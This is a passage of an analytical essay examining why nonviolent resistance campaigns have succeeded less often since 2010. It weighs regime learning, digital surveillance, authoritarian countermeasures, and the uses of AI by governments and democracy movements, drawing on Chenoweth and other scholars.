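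Yet several of these movements brought down governments. In Bangladesh, the authorities killed hundreds of people in July 2024, public outrage grew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country in August. In Nepal, rioters quickly overtook a mass nonviolent march. Dozens of people died the next day, and a crowd burned down the parliament building. The government fell, and young activists used the chat platform Discord to choose an interim government. Protests in Madagascar ended in a military coup against the president.

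These cases fit poorly with the 2020 explanation. Leaderless movements that organized online, some accompanied by serious violence, achieved what would normally count as success in Chenoweth's data. In Nepal, the activists even made a difficult collective decision online. But a few famous victories are weak evidence about the average campaign, and results elsewhere were much worse. In Tanzania, a crackdown on youth protests after an election killed more than a thousand people in late 2025.

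Young people's involvement may have helped campaigns succeed. Chenoweth and Cebul report that between 1990 and 2020, campaigns succeeded in 56 of the 100 cases where young people made up more than half of the front-line participants, and in 35 of the other 99. Campaigns with many young people also tended to face harsher repression, even though they were no more likely to use violence. In Madagascar, the protests became more chaotic only after police used tear gas and rubber bullets. Chenoweth and Cebul write that state repression clearly provoked many of the violent incidents in the recent protests, which supports the view that violent flanks are partly an effect of repression.

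Race Maksimovic and Raqib (2026) argue in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* that regimes have modernized their repression while movements have reduced nonviolent struggle to street protest, "mistaking visibility for leverage." Breza Race Maksimovic works for CANVAS, which supports pro-democracy activists, and Jamila Raqib directs the Albert Einstein Institution, which studies and promotes strategic nonviolent action. In a shorter version for the Institution, they call the problem an "innovation gap." Their explanation is close to Chenoweth's second cause but gives regimes a larger part. They propose rebuilding noncooperation, finding ways to counter smart repression, and sharing lessons between movements.

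They also object that researchers measure success too narrowly, by whether a leader falls in a single round of protest, and so overlook real gains. The criticism is fair, but Chenoweth applied the same standard to the 1990s, so it would explain the decline only if recent campaigns were more likely than earlier ones to achieve something after the one-year window closes. Judging campaigns over a longer period would also remove some victories from the count. Race Maksimovic and Raqib name Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004, and Tunisia and Egypt in 2011 as uprisings that people once treated as proof that the method worked, and point out that several of these countries have since become less democratic.

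## Repression, regime learning and digital surveillance

Chenoweth's emphasis on the role of regimes has risen, fallen and risen again since 2016. In *The Rise of Nonviolent Resistance* (2016), Chenoweth called the drop in success rates since 2010 "puzzling." In another 2016 article, Chenoweth mentioned skeptics who thought the internet helped governments watch and entrap activists as much as it helped activists organize.

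In January 2017, in *Trends in Nonviolent Resistance and State Response*, Chenoweth suggested as one possibility that governments had learned smart repression. According to Peace Science Digest, other possibilities Chenoweth considered were that many groups new to nonviolent methods lacked strategic skill, that more campaigns contained violence, and that governments had become better at keeping their security forces loyal. When smart repression fails, a government may turn to mass killing. Chenoweth pointed out, according to Waging Nonviolence, that such violence sometimes subdues a movement but can also bring it new supporters and split the regime.

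By 2019 Chenoweth was putting technology first among the reasons for the decline. Chenoweth told Nicholasen that the digital age had produced "an age of smart repression," in which regimes had offset any advantage the internet once gave activists. People reveal their opinions and contacts online, so police can pick out organizers and leave the crowd alone. Chenoweth said that police in Ferguson, Missouri, had singled out activists in this way.

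The main example was Sudan in 2011. President Omar al-Bashir's government apparently expected an uprising like those in Tunisia and Egypt, and someone in its security services created a Facebook event calling for one, with artwork that looked like a young activist's. About 17,000 people signed up. Security forces arrested some of those who came, tortured some of them for their passwords, and used the accounts to find others. In a talk for Harvard Kennedy School alumni, Chenoweth said this was part of the reason the Arab uprisings did not spread to Sudan as they did elsewhere.

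The trap illustrates well how a government can use social media against a protest, but little can be inferred from it about the decline in general. Chenoweth told Nicholasen that the government had "allegedly" anticipated an uprising, and a mass movement brought down the same government in April 2019.

### Why the 2020 essay put movements first

In the 2020 essay, Chenoweth called explanations based on the political environment "the most tempting" and then argued against most of them.

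One proposed explanation for the decline is that movements now face more entrenched regimes, such as those in Belarus, Iran, Russia, Syria, Turkey and Venezuela. Chenoweth objected that observers tend to call a regime unshakable until a movement topples it, and then decide that it was weak all along. The governments of Omar al-Bashir in Sudan, Augusto Pinochet in Chile and Erich Honecker in East Germany had all looked permanent. Syria has since become another example, although Thaler (2026), in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, notes that Bashar al-Assad's fall could be taken as an argument for armed struggle.

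The objection shows that people judge a regime's strength badly, but it doesn't show that regimes are as weak as they were in the 1980s. To test whether regimes have grown stronger, researchers would have to rate each regime's strength before a campaign began and see whether the average rating had risen over time.

Another explanation was that the United States had retreated from promoting democracy, especially after Donald Trump's election in 2016. Chenoweth cites the sociologist Daniel Ritter, who argued that autocrats after the Cold War had to appear to respect human rights to keep their democratic allies and patrons. In 2011, for example, Egypt's dependence on foreign aid made its army sensitive to American scrutiny. On this view, governments would be more willing to use violence against protesters without that pressure.

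Chenoweth thought the argument had some merit but gave the United States too much credit. The country had helped install autocrats such as Pinochet and the Shah of Iran, and foreign patrons often have little control over what their allies do at home. Historically, participation and defections had mattered much more than foreign governments.

The timing also counts against this explanation, at least if the retreat began in earnest in 2016. Dahl and colleagues found that by about 2014, mass mobilization no longer had a clear effect on transitions to democracy. A slower loss of foreign pressure could still have contributed. Thaler thinks it did, and adds that violent governments now get weapons, technology and support from authoritarian states.

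Chenoweth was less dismissive of regime learning, the idea that governments study past uprisings to defeat the next one. Several decades ago, mass nonviolent uprisings often surprised autocrats, who struggled to suppress them without creating sympathy for the protesters. Today's autocrats have a long record of successful campaigns to learn from. They can infiltrate a movement and provoke it into violence before it has broad support. Chenoweth allowed that states may have become better at anticipating and suppressing resistance, but still found changes in the movements "the most compelling explanations."

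That ranking was a judgment, since the essay has no statistical comparison of the two sets of causes. Chenoweth cited historical cases against the other two explanations but offered no comparable evidence against regime learning.

### The four countermeasures

Chenoweth gave more weight to the role of regimes in a 2022 article, *Can Nonviolent Resistance Survive COVID-19?* Using NAVCO 1.4 data, the article reported the lowest success rates for nonviolent campaigns in more than a century. It described authoritarian strategies that governments had standardized over the previous 15 years in response to mass movements.

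Chenoweth's first explanation in the April 2025 lecture was that the opponents of mass movements "have become better at defeating them in general." Chenoweth said that governments were copying and helping one another in a "new autocratic alliance." Movements win by attracting large and varied crowds, drawing away the ruler's pillars of support, making repression backfire, and changing tactics. According to Chenoweth, autocrats now know this as well as activists do, and have developed four strategies in response.

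Regimes' first strategy is to prevent defection. Instructors teach soldiers and police that protesters will try to put carnations in their gun barrels, that foreign enemies are behind the protests, and that giving in would betray the country. Rulers pay off their inner circle in advance and purge, jail or execute people they suspect of disloyalty. They also divide the security forces so that one part can defect without the others, and leave some of the violence to men in plain clothes. Under such a system, the police who ignored the order to fire in Belgrade in 2000 might not have decided the outcome, because another force could have taken over.

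Governments also try to control information. They buy or prosecute independent media, spread rumors and propaganda, monitor activists, and shut down the internet when it suits them. After its coup in February 2021, Myanmar's military cut off internet access so that people could not organize on Facebook. When it had done something terrible to an activist, it restored access long enough for the news to spread, then cut it off again. Chenoweth said the military had imported this technique from another authoritarian regime.

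Outrage helps a movement only if people can act on it together, so publicity about brutality may not hurt a government as the theory of backfire predicts. Myanmar's military let people learn about the violence but kept them from planning a response. By contrast, Hosni Mubarak's internet shutdown in Egypt in 2011 angered people and left them no way to find out what was happening except to go outside, so it drew far more of them into the streets, as Chenoweth told Lau.

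In Myanmar, the effect of shutdowns is hard to isolate because the military also used harsh violence. Thaler writes that protesters turned to long-established ethnic armed groups for training and weapons, and that the resulting war was shifting in the military's favor five years later.

The third strategy is selective repression. A government picks people it can easily misrepresent, accuses them of terrorism, treason or plotting a coup, and jails them instead of killing them. This leaves no massacre to film, like the one a cameraman filmed in Dili in 1991, and anyone who defends the prisoner has to argue about the charges. Review of Democracy's *Outpaced by Autocrats?* (2026), a podcast with Race Maksimovic and Raqib, adds tax investigations and laws against "foreign agents". These can exhaust an organization without visible violence.

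The last strategy is to divide and rule. Governments organize their own supporters, scapegoat minorities, and set factions within a movement against one another. This works against broad participation. A movement that the public identifies with one ethnic group or party has trouble recruiting from the others and has fewer personal connections to soldiers and officials.

None of the four directly targets a movement's ability to change tactics, although surveillance can warn a government that a strike is coming. Many of the methods are also old. Rulers purged officers and paid informers long before the 1990s, when nonviolent campaigns had their best decade. To explain the decline, Chenoweth would need to show that governments now use these methods more often or more effectively. Chenoweth said in the lecture that they do and gave examples, but did not give figures on how many governments had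 adopted each method or when.

### How surveillance weakens a movement

Cebul and Pinckney (2021) give the fullest account of surveillance in *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action*, written for the United States Institute of Peace. They start from the idea that a movement needs "free spaces," where people can speak frankly and plan without the government watching. Merchants' associations in Iran's bazaars served this purpose in the 1970s, as did East German churches in the 1980s. Companies and governments can read much of what people write on social media, which at first looked like an ideal free space.

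A government that monitors online conversations can identify organizers early and act before a crowd forms. When officials in Chengdu, China, learned of online plans for a Saturday demonstration, they extended the work week through the weekend, so they did not need to use tear gas or make mass arrests.

Cebul and Pinckney argue that this makes backfire less likely, because the public sees less violence. It also gives soldiers and police fewer occasions to defect. They are most likely to disobey orders they consider excessive, and their superiors don't have to give such orders if the police have already arrested the organizers. In Tunisia, military leaders refused to suppress the uprising that began in 2010, and President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled.

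Automation may also change who carries out repression. Informers, censors and police officers have friends and relatives among the public. During Ukraine's Orange Revolution in 2004, opposition figures used family ties to reach informal agreements with people in the military that soldiers would not attack peaceful protesters. Cameras have no such ties, and a small group of well-paid engineers is easier for a ruler to watch and keep loyal.

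The threat of surveillance can deter protest even when the government is bluffing. In the Harvard Kennedy School talk, Chenoweth described a text message that Muammar Gaddafi's government sent to every mobile phone in Libya in the first days of the 2011 protests, saying that it was watching and telling people to stay home. The government probably could not have tracked down everyone who disobeyed. But governments and the companies that sell them surveillance software hide their capabilities, so activists can't tell which threats are real.

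### Whether surveillance explains the decline

Chenoweth uses cases and other scholars' work to infer the role of surveillance and regime learning, but has not shown that any measure of surveillance accounts for the fall in the success rate. In a February 2025 workshop report, Chenoweth attributed the decline "at least in part" to changing technology, citing their own unpublished manuscript, *The End of People Power*. In late 2026, Chenoweth still described the decline as "puzzling" on their website.

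The 2010s had a record number of new nonviolent campaigns. If surveillance mainly stopped protests before they grew, that number should have fallen. Early arrests might even raise the measured success rate, because NAVCO leaves out movements that never grow large, and those that grow despite the arrests would tend to be stronger. In China, Cebul and Pinckney's best example, surveillance may keep campaigns from growing large enough to count as failures.

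Surveillance can therefore lower the success rate only by weakening campaigns that have already started. It could keep them small by removing organizers and frightening potential recruits, which would fit the fall in average peak participation. Holmberg also found that defections and backfire had become rarer. Surveillance could have caused this, but so could movements becoming smaller and less diverse.

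The timing suggests that recent technology explains at most part of the decline. By Chenoweth and Shay's dating, the decline began well before governments had today's facial recognition and artificial intelligence, though these tools could still have sped it up.

Researchers could test this by comparing countries before and after their governments acquired a particular technology, using similar countries that did not acquire it as a control. Governments that expect unrest are the most likely to buy surveillance equipment, and unless researchers accounted for this, the technology could appear to cause protests, or appear useless because its buyers already faced the strongest movements.

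Movements can still succeed under surveillance. Thaler notes that the recent youth-led uprisings, such as Nepal's, got around it by using both digital tools and personal networks. In Serbia, according to Review of Democracy, a student movement that had learned from its predecessors won a parliamentary majority in late 2026. These victories are good evidence that movements can adapt, but they don't show how many other movements surveillance has defeated.

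### Whether violent and nonviolent campaigns fail for the same reason

In the 2025 lecture, Chenoweth supported the view that regimes have contributed to the decline by pointing out that armed movements are also succeeding less often. This suggests that something "global and systemic" is affecting both armed and unarmed movements. If so, the reason can't simply be that peaceful protest has stopped working.

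This is less convincing because armed success was already falling in the 1980s and 1990s, while nonviolent success was rising. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union financed and armed dozens of rebel groups. In a 2020 essay, Chenoweth cites the end of that support to explain why armed campaigns became rarer, and Thaler cites it as one reason they became less effective. The loss of support did not affect unarmed movements in the same way, but it can't be the only cause of the decline in armed success, which began well before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

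After 2010, nonviolent and armed campaigns both succeeded less often. In the 2019 interview, Chenoweth gave preliminary figures through 2017 that compared the most recent eight years with the average over the whole period of the book. Nonviolent success had fallen from about 50 to 33 percent and violent success from 27 to 10 percent, or 17 percentage points each. But the long-run average for armed campaigns includes the years before their decline began, so much of their fall had probably happened before those eight years.

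A common cause would also have to harm both nonviolent and armed movements. Surveillance might, because guerrillas need secrecy even more than protesters do, and so might military aid from other autocrats. But several of the countermeasures described in the lecture would do little against an insurgency. Public outrage at arrests isn't usually why guerrillas win, and teaching soldiers to distrust protesters who offer them carnations matters less when their opponents are armed.

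Chenoweth and Kang's finding on reform movements is better support, because those movements have different aims from revolutions but use many of the same methods. Their growing share of defeats could reflect more effective repression, but it could also reflect a general weakening of movements that organize online and rely on marches. The finding is also the main new evidence behind Chenoweth's change in emphasis since 2020. Chenoweth had already reported in the 2020 essay that armed campaigns were succeeding less often, but did not conclude from this that regimes were the main cause.

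### Artificial intelligence

In a 2025 lecture mainly about what artificial intelligence (AI) could do for democracy movements, Chenoweth said that governments use AI chiefly in three of the four countermeasures: controlling information, repressing selectively, and dividing opponents. AI can sort through surveillance data, produce propaganda, and test which messages work. Cebul and Pinckney would add the fourth countermeasure, since they expect automation to make rulers less dependent on people who might defect.

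Chenoweth worries that movements have been slow to adopt the technology themselves, and that this may be widening the gap between them and governments. At a workshop in December 2024, activists, social scientists and technologists proposed using AI to map a ruler's pillars of support, detect infiltrators, track police responses and rehearse a government's likely reaction to a plan. Activists had already used an algorithm to search polling station footage from Russia's 2018 election, and found hundreds of cases of apparent ballot stuffing. The Russian government then stopped releasing such footage.

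The participants also worried that a movement that enters its plans into a commercial AI system may expose those plans to surveillance, and that models trained on censored material may repeat a government's view of events. In the lecture, Chenoweth said that an AI strategic adviser trained on the past 125 years of civil resistance would learn from campaigns whose methods may no longer work as well.

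Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian (2026), in *AI for Democracy Movements*, report on a second workshop, held in December 2025. Most participants thought that rejecting AI outright would put movements further behind. They wanted people to remain responsible for strategy, and some feared that automating routine work would deprive new organizers of experience they learn from. Activists were already experimenting with AI. In Venezuela, AI newscasters reported on the government's crackdown in 2024, and in Belarus, activists put forward a chatbot as a fake candidate to protest restrictions on the opposition.

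The group planned a code of conduct for movements, closer ties with technologists, and a rigorous evaluation of promising tools in the fall and winter of 2026. No one has yet measured whether AI makes movements more likely to win, so the case for it rests on what it might do for them.
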